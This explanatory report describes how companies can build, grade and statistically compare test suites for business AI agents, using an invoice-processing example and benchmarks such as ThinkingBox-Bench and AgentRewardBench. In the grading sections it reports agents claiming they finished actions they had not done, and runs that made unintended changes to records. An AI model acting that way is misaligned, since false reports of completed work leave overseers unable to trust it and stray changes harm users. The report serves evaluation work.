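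The expected result should also require only details that the agent can work out from the request and the tool instructions. In one benchmark that Kang and colleagues used, an agent that makes the right decision still fails if it records the decision with nonstandard values. If the invoice system accepts only the code "SUP" for a supervisor's review, the agent needs a way to find that out.

A second operator then solves the case without seeing the expected result. Anthropic's standard calls for two experts to independently reach the same verdict on whether the work passes. Other projects have people review finished cases instead. *I-PTC* (2026) had two of its authors check each task for hidden assumptions, such as a missing time zone or no rule for breaking ties. *AgencyBench* (2026) required all four of its expert reviewers to agree. Solving the case blind is probably a stronger check, because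 a reviewer may accept a plausible answer without working through the problem.

Suppose the second clerk gets an invoice for $10,200, exactly 2% over the order. The first clerk approved it, but the second reads "within 2%" as "less than 2%" and sends it to the supervisor. The company should ask whoever owns the policy, clarify the wording and keep the case. If nobody can settle the question, it should discard the case, since it could learn nothing about the agent from a failure.

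The $10,240 invoice could cause a similar disagreement. If it includes $100 for shipping and the order doesn't, the goods are only 1.4% over the order. The test case has to state whether shipping counts.

A test case can have a clear expected result even when the request is vague. If two clerks would both ask which invoice the sender meant, the expected result is to ask. But these cases are harder to write. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks where an agent should act with tasks where it should hold back. Three people judged whether each task was well designed, and cases with an unclear requested action were among the hardest to get right.

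Finally, someone runs a worked solution from a fresh copy of the data to prove that the case is solvable, as Banerjee and colleagues did for their customer-service tasks. It also helps to run a strong agent on the case. Anthropic warns that if a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

The finished test case for the $10,240 invoice might look like this.

| Field | Content |
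|---|---|
| Request | "Please process invoice 4471 from Harrow Paper." |
| Starting state | Invoice 4471 for $10,240, unprocessed. Order 8820 for $10,000, with all goods received. Both totals include shipping. No earlier invoice for this order. |
| Date and policy | 3 March 2026. The clerk may approve invoices up to and including 2% over the order. |
| Tools allowed | Look up invoices, orders and deliveries; approve; send to a supervisor; return to the buyer; reject |
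| Expected result | The invoice is with the supervisor, with a note that it is $240 over the order. |
| Forbidden changes | Any payment, and any change to the order, the supplier's details or other invoices |
| Pass rule | The expected result is present and there are no forbidden changes. |
| Source | Clerk's log, with the supplier's name and account number replaced |
| Checks | A second clerk reached the same result without seeing it, and the worked solution passes. |
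| Type, frequency and cost | More than 2% over; 70 per 1,000 invoices; $240 per mistake |

The first seven fields define the test. The last three help the company maintain the case and decide how much weight it should have.

### What each source of cases misses

The clerk's log is only one possible source, and each source has gaps.

| Source | Main strength | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written by operators | Clear requests with well-understood answers | Habits that operators forget to mention, and the untidy wording of real requests |
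| Recorded sessions | Real wording, files and mix of requests | Work that people haven't yet tried giving to an agent |
| Production failures | Mistakes known to matter | Errors nobody noticed, and work the agent already does well |
| Synthetic variants | Many cases at low cost | Complications that their designer didn't think of |

Operators can contribute difficult cases that rarely appear in a log, but some of their work has no answer that a test can check. Specialists gave Salapa a case with a complete set of accounting entries and asked why certain accounts had turned positive. Salapa left it out because there was no figure or process to check an explanation against. A suite therefore provides little information about this kind of work, even when it takes up much of an operator's day.

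Writing cases by hand can also take a long time. *Anchor* (2026) reports that the 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated business, took about 3,000 hours. That is about 17 hours per task, including the time spent building the simulated company.

Recorded sessions often show that people ask for different things than designers assumed. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examined 4,782 sessions in programming tools made by JetBrains. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, but well under half of the users' messages in the longer JetBrains sessions. The other messages included requests to explain code, answer questions, plan and review.

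Production failures are a good first source of test cases for a company that already has an agent. Anthropic suggests beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. But it notes that user feedback is sparse and tilts toward severe problems. Users might never complain, for example, about an agent that sends too many ordinary invoices to the supervisor.

A failure can also be hard to reproduce, because the model may respond differently the second time and the records may have changed. *Chronicle* (2026) records the responses of the model and the tools during the original run, so a developer can replay most of the recording and run new code only at the point being tested. In tests on six recorded failures, full replays gave identical results 20 times in a row.

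A suite made only of past failures can't show whether a fix has broken something else. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system for improving small models after deployment, adds a sample of cases that the model already handles correctly. This sample covers the different kinds of input and is 30% to 100% as large as the set of failures.

Synthetic variants are most useful for testing the exact limits of a known rule. From one invoice, a program can easily make others for $10,199, $10,200 and $10,201. Programs are less good at reproducing a whole job. *Anchor* reports that another benchmark, EntWorld, generated 1,756 business tasks from database structures, but most only require the agent to look something up.

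### How EnterpriseClawBench was built from workplace sessions

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated most of this procedure. It used sessions from March to May 2026 in which employees of an AI startup with a staff of more than 100 asked an agent for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and web pages. The researchers split and merged the conversations into 5,291 possible tasks and kept 852 (16%).

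The main checks removed tasks that nobody could repeat fairly.

| Check | Example of a rejected request |
|---|---|
| The message has at least 10 characters | A message containing only "?" |
| The input files are available | An evaluation based on a transcript that the researchers couldn't recover |
| The links work | An analysis of a competitor based on an article that wouldn't load |
| The purpose is clear | An instruction to "automatically deliver" something, which the original agent hadn't understood either |

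Privacy redaction had removed some links from the logs. The researchers restored a link only if the surrounding text matched a single link to the same website in the original session, or if the session contained only one public link to that website. Otherwise, they rejected the task.

They then rewrote each remaining request as a single message. In one session, an employee wanted a daily project report and sent the material in several messages, mixed with group-chat notices and account codes. The rewritten request was 1,859 characters long, down from 4,803, and listed the input files, the colleagues' progress notes and the previous day's report as a template.

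Rewriting makes a task repeatable but removes part of the work. The employee had told the agent to wait until all three items had arrived, but an agent taking the test gets everything at once. The checks also exclude requests that needed a clarifying question. The scores therefore apply to clear, complete requests, and an agent might well do worse on the messages employees actually send.

People audited 120 of the 852 tasks, and the researchers used those 120 to compare 32 combinations of model and harness. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex, had an average quality score of 0.663 out of 1. This score is based largely on a language model's ratings and is not the share of tasks completed.

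Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in the Claude Code, DeepAgents and OpenClaw harnesses, but only 0.458 in Hermes. Two other Claude models also did worse in Hermes. Zhong and colleagues found that Hermes more often blocked the models' actions while checking for approval, passed blocked work to other agents, or cut off long results before the model had produced its file. The same Claude model often completed those tasks in another harness.

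Changing the harness therefore lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by at least 0.16, several times the model's gap to the best combination. A company could blame the model for a problem in the surrounding software. But approval checks may be worth having when a person is available to respond, so the result doesn't show that Hermes would be a poor choice for every business.

The researchers also ran four models in DeepAgents on all 852 tasks. GPT-5.5 came first with 0.766, followed by Sonnet 4.6 with 0.749, Claude Haiku 4.5 with 0.632 and GPT-4.1-mini with 0.336. The ranking broadly matches the one on the audited tasks, which suggests that the automatic procedure is good enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones. But Sonnet's score was more than 0.1 higher than on the audited subset in the same harness. The subset may be harder, and scores from the two sets aren't directly comparable.

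Zhong and colleagues published their method but not the tasks, because the data includes internal conversations, attachments and business documents. They hid names, links and amounts even in the examples they published. Outsiders therefore can't inspect the tasks or repeat the results. A company building a suite for its own use can keep more original detail, but it still needs authorisation and limits on who can see the data. If it uses a model hosted by a vendor, running the suite sends the vendor whatever the agent reads.

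Lv and colleagues were able to release their 281 tasks, but the suite's coverage is narrower because tasks that depended on private services, login details or confidential files were more likely to be excluded. To limit the effect of filtering on the mix of requests, they chose their sample before applying the strictest quality checks. Sampling only from the tasks that passed could have favoured whatever was easiest to test.

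The researchers compared the final tasks with 76,155 original sessions on four features: the type of task, the number of user messages, the number of tools available and the number of tool calls. For each feature, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, was below 0.05. The mix of tasks was therefore close to the original on those features, though the tasks could still differ in ways the researchers didn't measure.

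### Suite size and rare cases

A small suite can be enough early on, when each change to an agent tends to have a large effect. For a more mature analytics agent at Meta, *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) used 200 questions to estimate the full benchmark score with an average error of about one percentage point. But a suite can give an accurate average and still contain none of the cases where failures would cost the company most.

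If a type of case makes up a share p of all requests, the probability that a random sample of n requests contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Duplicates are 0.5% of the invented company's invoices, so a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none (0.995¹⁰⁰). The company would need to sample 598 invoices for a 95% chance of including at least one duplicate, and a single duplicate would be little evidence of how reliably the agent catches them.

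A test suite should include more of the rare, costly cases than ordinary traffic would supply, and the score should be corrected for this. Software engineers have long done something similar. Williams (2014), in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, teaches John Musa's method of dividing test cases among a product's functions by how often people use them and how critical they are.

Suppose the company builds a suite of 100 invoices, including 20 duplicates, and an agent gets these results.

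| Type of invoice | Share of invoices | Cases in the suite | Passed | Expected cost of errors per 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2% of the order | 90% | 40 | 40 | $0 |
| More than 2% over | 7% | 25 | 24 | $672 |
| No purchase order | 2.5% | 15 | 12 | $10,000 |
| Duplicate | 0.5% | 20 | 10 | $25,000 |
| Total | 100% | 100 | 86 | $35,672 |

The plain pass rate is 86%, but this reflects the company's choice of cases. To estimate the pass rate on ordinary traffic, it weights each type by its share of invoices:

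S = Σ w·p,

where w is a type's share of invoices and p is the agent's pass rate on that type. This gives 99.0%. Lv and colleagues define a similar score for their benchmark, which also guarantees a minimum number of cases in rare categories.

Even with a 99% pass rate, the agent's errors would cost about $35,700 per 1,000 invoices. The company calculates this figure by multiplying the expected number of errors of each type by the cost of one error, then adding up the results. Duplicates account for 70% of the total. The company could let the agent handle ordinary invoices and add a separate check for duplicates.

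These figures depend on two uncertain estimates. With 10 passes in 20 attempts, the agent's true pass rate on duplicates could easily be 30% or 70%. The company's estimate that 5 invoices in 1,000 are duplicates may also be wrong, especially if it has paid some without noticing.

The same reasoning can help decide which cases to run when there isn't enough time or money to run them all. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, scored 70 airline tasks from τ-bench by the consequences of failure, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an action that can't be undone. They used 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent to compare ways of choosing 50 runs. They weighted each failure by its task's score, and the table shows each method's total as a share of the highest possible total.

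| How the method chose runs | Share of the highest possible total |
|---|---|
| Each task in turn | 24.9% |
| Mostly tasks with high failure rates so far | 66.5% |
| Mostly tasks with a high failure rate multiplied by cost | 82.1% |
| Cost, past results and a prediction from the task's features | 86.1% |

Multiplying the failure rate by the cost was almost as good as the most elaborate method, so a company could get most of the benefit with a spreadsheet. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. With 700 runs, even taking each task in turn found 81.2%. The measure also counts a task every time it fails, so a method can score well by rerunning a few known failures. A company looking for new problems would probably gain less.

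Choosing cases this way makes the raw failure rate too high, just as the extra duplicates did in the invoice suite. Weighting can't correct for types of request that are missing from the suite, such as foreign-currency invoices if none arrived while the company was keeping its log. It is therefore worth occasionally adding a few randomly chosen recent requests, even though most will be ordinary.

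## How is a test case graded?

A grader, usually a program, applies a test case's pass rule to what the agent did. There are four main grading methods, and many suites combine them.

| Method | What the company examines | Work it suits | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | Records after the agent has finished | Creating or changing records | Failing correct work in an unexpected form |
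| Reference answer | The agent's reply | Questions with one right answer | Failing a right answer in other words, or passing a false claim |
| Action check | The agent's tool calls | Required steps that leave no trace in the records | Failing a valid alternative route |
| LLM judge with a written rubric | The reply, and often a log of the run | Notes, explanations and other free text | Accepting the agent's own account of its work |

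### End-state checks

An end-state check is code that, like AppWorld's tests, inspects the database after the agent has finished. For the $10,240 invoice, which should go to a supervisor with a note that it is $240 over the order, the check could look like this:

```
before = snapshot(database)
run(agent, "Please process invoice 4471 from Harrow Paper.")
after = snapshot(database)

invoice = after.invoices[4471]
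changes = differences(before, after, ignore = ["last_edited"])
allowed = ["invoice 4471: status", "invoice 4471: note"]

passed = (invoice.status == "SUP"
          and 240 in amounts(invoice.note)
          and every change in changes is in allowed)
```

The last condition tests that nothing else changed. The `differences` function lists every edited field and every added or deleted row in all tables. If the agent also paid the invoice, a new row would appear in the payments table and the run would fail. The snapshot has to cover everything the agent can change, including any emails it sends.

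The `amounts` function reads sums of money as numbers. A plain text search for "240" would also match "$10,240", so a note that gave only the invoice total would wrongly pass.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in ThinkingBox-Bench, a benchmark from Microsoft and several universities. It has 507 tasks in retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two companies' internal help desks. Each task has a golden state, the exact contents the database should have at the end. The agent can reach this state by any route, but a wrong, missing or extra change fails the run.

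Eighteen models each ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had similar pass rates, 66.5% and 65.4%, but Opus 5 passed 241 tasks in all 20 runs, while GPT-5.4 passed only 128. Of 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models, 78% left a wrong value in some field, 25% lacked a required change and 43% made an unintended one. Unintended changes are common enough that a business suite should always test for them.

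ThinkingBox-Bench, which Kang and colleagues used, also fails correct decisions recorded with nonstandard values, because it requires a strict match with a golden state. Suppose the invoice system also has a reason field, and the golden state contains "OVER_LIMIT" where the agent wrote "over the 2% limit". If another program reads that field, the failure is fair, provided the agent could have found the right code. If only people read it, the company should accept equivalent values or convert both values to a standard form before comparing them, as WebArena's repaired checks do with dates.

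Grading against a single golden state also works only when a test case has one right outcome. Li and colleagues left out workflows with several defensible resolutions. A company that can't leave them out can list several acceptable end states for each test case.

### Comparison with a reference answer

Some tasks leave nothing in the database to inspect. When a recruiter asks which source of candidates works best, for example, the agent produces only an answer, so the grader has to compare it with a reference answer.

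Numbers and categories are the easiest answers to compare. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 99 industrial maintenance tasks, such as estimating how many more cycles a jet engine can run before it fails. Its code accepts a numerical estimate within a set tolerance and requires a diagnosed fault to match a label.

Answers in words are harder to grade. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a WebArena task that asks for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park but failed because it answered in a full sentence, and the original grading required the park's name alone. The separate answer fields in WebArena's repaired grading are meant to prevent this.

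A more serious problem arises when the task requires an action. An agent can reply that it has sent the invoice to the supervisor when it hasn't, and a grader that reads only the reply will pass it. Failed runs in ThinkingBox-Bench often looked finished. In 85% of them, the agent ended with a closing message and no open question. In 67%, it had also called a tool that changes records, and its last tool call returned no explicit error.

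A grader that relied on all of these signs would have passed that 67%. If it had also passed every successful run, it would have reported a pass rate of 78.5%, compared with a true rate of 34.4%.

Checking only the database, by contrast, misses errors in what the agent tells the user. ThinkingBox-Bench does not check these messages for 477 of its 507 tasks. An agent could correctly send the invoice to the supervisor, wrongly tell the supplier that payment is on its way, and still pass. A joint test requires both the message and the database to be right.

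| Agent's message | Invoice in the database | Message only | Database only | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With the supervisor" | With the supervisor | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "With the supervisor" | Still unprocessed | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "Approved for payment" | With the supervisor | Fail | Pass | Fail |

In OfficePrism, Liu and colleagues use a joint test, which an agent passes only if both its message and the database are correct. The median pass rate was 67.9%, and it would have been 74.9% if they had graded only the message or 82.6% if they had graded only the database. The database-only rate is higher partly because some tasks only require the agent to look something up. The database should stay unchanged in those tasks, so an agent that does nothing passes the database check.

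In 104 of the tasks, the agent has to write text into a record. An exact comparison would fail answers that differ only harmlessly in wording, so Liu and colleagues compare the structure of the database with code and check the text with a language model. The model accepts different wording but rejects invented facts, missing text and text about the wrong thing.

### Checks on the actions taken

The crudest action check compares everything the agent did with one recorded sequence, so it fails an agent that uses a different but valid sequence. For example, if the clerk in the recording opened the invoice before the order, an agent that opened the order first would fail.

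Meta's Gaia2 benchmark avoids most of this problem. *ARE* (2025), which introduced it, describes 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with email, messages and a calendar. In one example, a user asks the agent to get a streaming password from their mother and forward it to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent looks for the reply in the chat app, but the mother sends it by email.

In *Gaia2* (2026), a program called a verifier grades the agent by comparing its actions with a reference set. The verifier ignores actions that change nothing, so the agent can read and search as much as it likes. Independent actions can come in any order, but an action that depends on another must follow it, and some actions must fall within a time window. Tool names and identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as the wording of a message.

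This method can still fail an agent that completes the task correctly. Because the tools and the number of calls must match the reference solution, an agent that moved a meeting by deleting it and creating a new one might fail if the reference solution edited the original. An end-state check could be written to accept either approach.

Action checks are most useful when part of the job, such as asking a customer for consent before cancelling an order, leaves no trace in the final records. They can also catch an agent that opens a confidential file it had no reason to read. In PHMForge, an agent that predicts an engine's remaining life must also check the prediction against known results. If it skips this step, the run counts as incomplete even when the prediction is accurate. A company should write action checks only for steps it would also require of an employee.

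### LLM judges with a written rubric

An LLM judge suits free text that code can't reliably assess. The judge needs a rubric, a written list of conditions, because an instruction such as "decide whether the note is good" leaves the standard up to the model. For the note to the supervisor, the rubric could have four yes-or-no questions:

- Does the note give the excess as $240 or 2.4%?
- Does it explain that the comparison is with the purchase order?
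- Does every amount in it match the records?
- Does it avoid suggesting that someone has already approved the invoice?

The judge also needs to see the records. Without them, it has to rely on the agent's account, which may be wrong. Lù and colleagues describe a run in which an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then said it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put the cereal in the cart and said so, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

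LLM judges can be very poor at spotting unwanted side effects. When Lù and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, only about 7% of the runs it flagged for side effects really had them. Code that compares the database before and after the run is much better at this.

A judge can also fail correct work. Shlomov and colleagues blamed the judge for one failure in IBM's recruitment suite, task 7, on which CUGA scored zero in all nine runs of the policy experiment. Correcting that verdict would raise the score with five policies from 78.2% to 82.1%. Repeating the test wouldn't have exposed the error, because the judge made it every time, so someone had to read the run to find it.

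The same experiment shows how much the choice of grader can affect a result. The five policies raised CUGA's score by 35.9 points (from 52.6% to 88.5%) when measured by the judge's yes-or-no verdicts, but by 23.1 points (from 50.0% to 73.1%) when measured by the accuracy of its API calls.

### Measured accuracy

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Precision is the share of the runs it passes that are actually correct, and recall is the share of the correct runs that it passes:

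precision = true passes / (true passes + false passes)

recall = true passes / (true passes + false fails)

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's verifier | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Benchmarks' own rules, in AgentRewardBench | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o as judge, in AgentRewardBench | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The Gaia2 result comes from 450 runs that people labelled. *Gaia2* reports the precision, and Patel and colleagues cite the recall. The other two rows come from six experts' labels of 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks. GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 12 judges tested, but three in ten of the runs it passed were wrong.

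The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and Gaia2's verifier has a big advantage. People wrote the reference actions for every scenario, so the language model only has to judge a few pieces of text, while the judges in AgentRewardBench had to decide from the request and the run whether the whole task had succeeded. A company can also improve its own grading by leaving as few questions as possible to the judge.

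Grading errors can also change which agent looks better. The next table shows the success rates that three graders gave the same four agents on WebArena before its grading was repaired.

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

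The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge and the rules both ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher, even though the judge was too generous and the rules were too strict. So two automatic graders can agree and both be wrong. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate a current model would be. The types of error they made are still worth testing for.

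Experts don't always agree either. When a second expert labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs, the two reached the same verdict on 89.3% of them. A raw percentage like this can be misleading, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum for substantial agreement.

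For PHMForge, Li and colleagues had pairs of experts rate 30 test cases on a four-point scale. Agreement between the experts (alpha) was 0.78 for realism, 0.74 for difficulty and 0.82 for the correctness of the reference answer. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same cases, its agreement with the experts' consensus was lower, at 0.61 overall, and ranged from 0.55 for realism to 0.71 for correctness.

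These ratings are about the quality of the test cases. PHMForge grades the agents' runs by fixed rules, so the 0.61 doesn't measure how well a judge would grade an agent. But it is a reason to be careful about asking a model for expert opinions, such as whether a task is realistic, rather than asking it questions it can check against the evidence.

### Calibrating a judge against operators

Before relying on a judge, a company should compare the judge's verdicts with those of the people who do the work. Two operators grade the same runs without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's, then settle their disagreements. If they often disagree, the company needs to clarify the rubric before it can attribute errors to the judge. Suppose they settle on verdicts for 100 runs of the invoice agent, and the judge's verdicts compare as follows.

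| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators pass | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Operators fail | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The judge's precision is 88% (66 of 75) and its recall is 94% (66 of 70). It agrees with the operators on 87 runs. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here pₑ is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60, so κ = 0.27/0.40, or about 0.68.

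The judge also passed 9 of the 30 wrong runs, or 30%. For a company worried about expensive mistakes, this rate may matter more than the precision, which depends on how good the agent is. If 95% of the agent's runs were correct, the same judge would have a precision of about 98% but would still pass 30% of the wrong runs.

The company should then read every disagreement, revise the rubric and test the judge on held-out runs.

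ThinkingBox-Bench ran a similar check on its simulated customers. Two language models looked for customer messages that contained details the customer had no basis for, and flagged 1,227 of 19,390. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages without seeing the models' labels. They agreed on 114 of the 120, with a kappa of 0.87, so the question was clear enough for people to answer consistently. Both accepted all 60 unflagged messages, but one confirmed only 32 of the flagged messages and the other only 30, so about half of the flags were false alarms.

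The sample revealed the problem because it contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged messages. A random sample of 120 would have included only about eight flagged messages, too few to reveal it. There were no errors among the 60 unflagged messages, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. At that rate, the models would have missed more than 1,000 problems in the 18,106 messages they cleared.

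### Changing the judge

Suppose the company in the invoice example switches to a judge that also passes 66 of the 70 correct runs, but only 3 of the 30 wrong ones. The new judge is clearly better, yet the agent's score falls from 75% to 69%. If the company introduced a new agent version at the same time, it could easily mistake the drop for a regression, while switching to a more lenient judge could hide a real regression.

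Patel and colleagues warn that changing the judge model shifts rankings and that adjusting its prompt moves scores. They cite an industrial monitoring system in which tighter prompting raised the agreement between a language model's classifications and a set of fixed rules from 0.68 to 0.91. They also argue that a change in the judge can't be detected without some independent grading to compare it with. If an agent's score holds steady on cases graded by code and drops only on cases graded by the judge, the judge is a likely cause.

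Published evaluations on ThinkingBox-Bench have used different judges. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and reported 65.4% for GPT-5.4 as the agent. Kang and colleagues used GPT-5 and reported 48.9% for the same agent model. The judge can explain only a small part of this gap, since it grades 30 of the 507 tasks in Li and colleagues' version. The harness, the simulated customer and the set of tasks also differed, and the two papers' results aren't enough to determine how much each difference contributed.

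The remedy is for the company to record the judge's exact model release, prompt, rubric and settings, and to use them for every agent version it compares. It should avoid a model name that always points to the vendor's latest release, because the judge could then change without the company deciding to change it.

Vendors retire old models, so the company will eventually have to replace the judge anyway. When it does, it should test the new judge on the runs that operators have graded, then use it to regrade the stored runs of earlier agent versions. The agents don't have to run again if the company has kept their messages, tool calls and the records before and after each run. In the invoice example, regrading would give the old version 69% as well, and the apparent regression would disappear. The company should also regrade stored runs when someone corrects the code of an end-state check.

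## How can a regression be told apart from chance?

An agent's results vary between runs even when the agent and the grading stay the same. Suppose a company has 100 test cases that an agent must pass before release, and the agent passes each one 99% of the time. Its chance of passing all 100 in one run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an unchanged agent would fail at least one case in about 63% of runs. To cut these false alarms to 5% of runs, it would need to pass each case about 99.95% of the time.

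The company could rerun failed cases and block the release only if a case fails again. This rule would block the unchanged agent only about 1% of the time. But if a new version passes one case only half the time, that case has a 25% chance of failing twice, so the company would usually miss the regression.

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the software. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) compare agent tests to flaky tests. A run may fail because of a real defect, the model's randomness, a condition in the surrounding systems or some combination, and one run can't show which.

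An agent's score can vary between runs even when the model's randomness is turned down. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst scores of the same agent version were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Scores still varied at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model choose the most likely next word every time. Small differences in how servers process requests can change an early word, and the agent may then take different steps to complete the task.

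### Paired comparison on IBM's tasks

The best way to compare two versions is to run both on the same test cases and count the cases whose results change. Shlomov and colleagues make this possible for IBM's recruitment suite by reporting the number of passes for each of the 26 tasks with no written policies, with two and with five. The table groups tasks with the same results.

| Tasks | No policies | Two policies | Five policies |
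|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 11, 13, 17, 20 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| 3, 6, 7, 15 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| 16, 19, 21, 22, 23 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| 9, 26 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| 14, 18 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| 12 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| 24 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 25 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |

For simplicity, this comparison counts a task as passed if CUGA passed it in at least two of the three runs. By that count, CUGA passed 13 tasks with no policies, 18 with two policies and 21 with five.

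McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose verdict changed. If the policies made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With g gains and l losses, the exact two-sided version is

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ,

where n = g + l, m is the smaller of g and l, and any result above 1 counts as 1. For eight gains and no losses, p = 2/2⁸, or about 0.008.

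| Change | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policies to two | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Two policies to five | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| No policies to five | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |

Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant. By that standard, the five policies together improved CUGA's results on this suite. The last three may well have helped, but three changed tasks are too few to tell. Even if no task got worse, at least six would have to improve for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

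When few tasks change, a single loss can greatly affect the p-value. If the five policies had also broken one task, the p-value for the whole change would have risen from 0.008 to 0.039. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for designing scientific instruments, reports the number of changed cases alongside each p-value, so readers can see how few cases a result depends on.

Pairing results by task makes the test more sensitive. Fisher's exact test compares two separate groups and gives p = 0.04 for 13 passes out of 26 against 21 out of 26. It doesn't account for the fact that the 21 tasks CUGA passed later included all 13 it passed at first.

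McNemar's test also treats each verdict as fixed, so *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) warns that a test on single runs doesn't show how much the results would differ if the agents ran again. Using the majority verdict from three runs helps, but an agent that passes a task only half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of passing it three times in a row.

### Changes in a single task

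Tasks 12 and 25 each lost one pass when IBM went from two policies to five. Both would count as regressions under a rule that reported every drop.

Fisher's test gives p = 1 for each drop, so the drops are not evidence of a regression. Across all three set-ups, CUGA passed task 12 in seven of nine runs. An unchanged agent with that pass rate would pass fewer of its second three runs than of its first three about 30% of the time. Shlomov and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's randomness, because CUGA occasionally left out the name of one data source. On task 25, the single pass with two policies may have been luck.

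The same caution applies to improvements. Shlomov and colleagues list tasks 12, 14 and 18 as fixed by the warnings about unreliable tools, because each rose from two passes to three. Those changes are just as small, and task 12 fell back to two.

If one version passes a task in all three runs and the other fails in all three, the statistical evidence of a difference is still weak. There are 20 ways to distribute three passes among six runs, and in two of them one version gets all the passes, so the two-sided Fisher p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs of each version, the same kind of split gives 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. A company that wants to test individual tasks therefore needs at least four runs of each version.

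When the counts are inconclusive, reading the answers can show whether a change is due to chance. On task 26, CUGA stopped giving a total instead of an average after IBM added a policy about exactly that mistake, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though p = 0.10.

### These tasks or new ones

A company may want to know whether a new version does better on the cases in its suite, or whether it will do better on similar requests in future. Running the same cases more times mainly helps answer the first question. Answering the second also requires more cases.

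With N test cases and r runs of each version per case, the standard error of the average change for new cases is roughly

SE = √[(B + W/r) / N],

where B is how much the true change varies from case to case, and W is the variation between repeated runs of the same case, added up for the two versions. Both are variances. Extra runs reduce W/r but not B. For a question about these particular cases, B drops out.

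Going from two policies to five raised CUGA's pass rate by 6.4 points. The standard error of that gain is about 2.6 points for these 26 tasks and 5.9 points for new tasks like them, so the gain is about two and a half standard errors for these tasks but only about one for new ones. Even unlimited runs of the same tasks would only reduce the standard error for new tasks to about 5.3 points. These estimates are rough, because a task that gave the same result three times could still vary.

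The strong result for all five policies is also less convincing for new tasks. Five of the eight gains came from the policy on the limits of the APIs. If those five count as one piece of evidence, there are four gains and p = 0.125.

Repeated runs can make a small suite look larger than it is. *Stateful CARS* (2026) included 90 paired runs of agents on τ-bench, but they covered only 15 tasks. Two repeats of the same set-up gave changes of −13.3 and +13.3 points. The researchers concluded that they needed 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

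### Changes hidden by the total

An agent can keep the same score while passing different cases. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash had 480 passes in each round, but 30 outcomes switched, so 15 must have been gains and 15 losses. The agent hadn't changed, so the losses weren't regressions. A company that saw the same pattern after an update couldn't tell from those two runs whether the update had caused any of the switches.

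The company can find out how much switching is normal by running the old version more than once and comparing the results. In a separate experiment, Banerjee and colleagues ran six agents three times under each of two simulated customers. With the set-up unchanged, two runs gave different results on between 4.9% and 9.6% of tasks.

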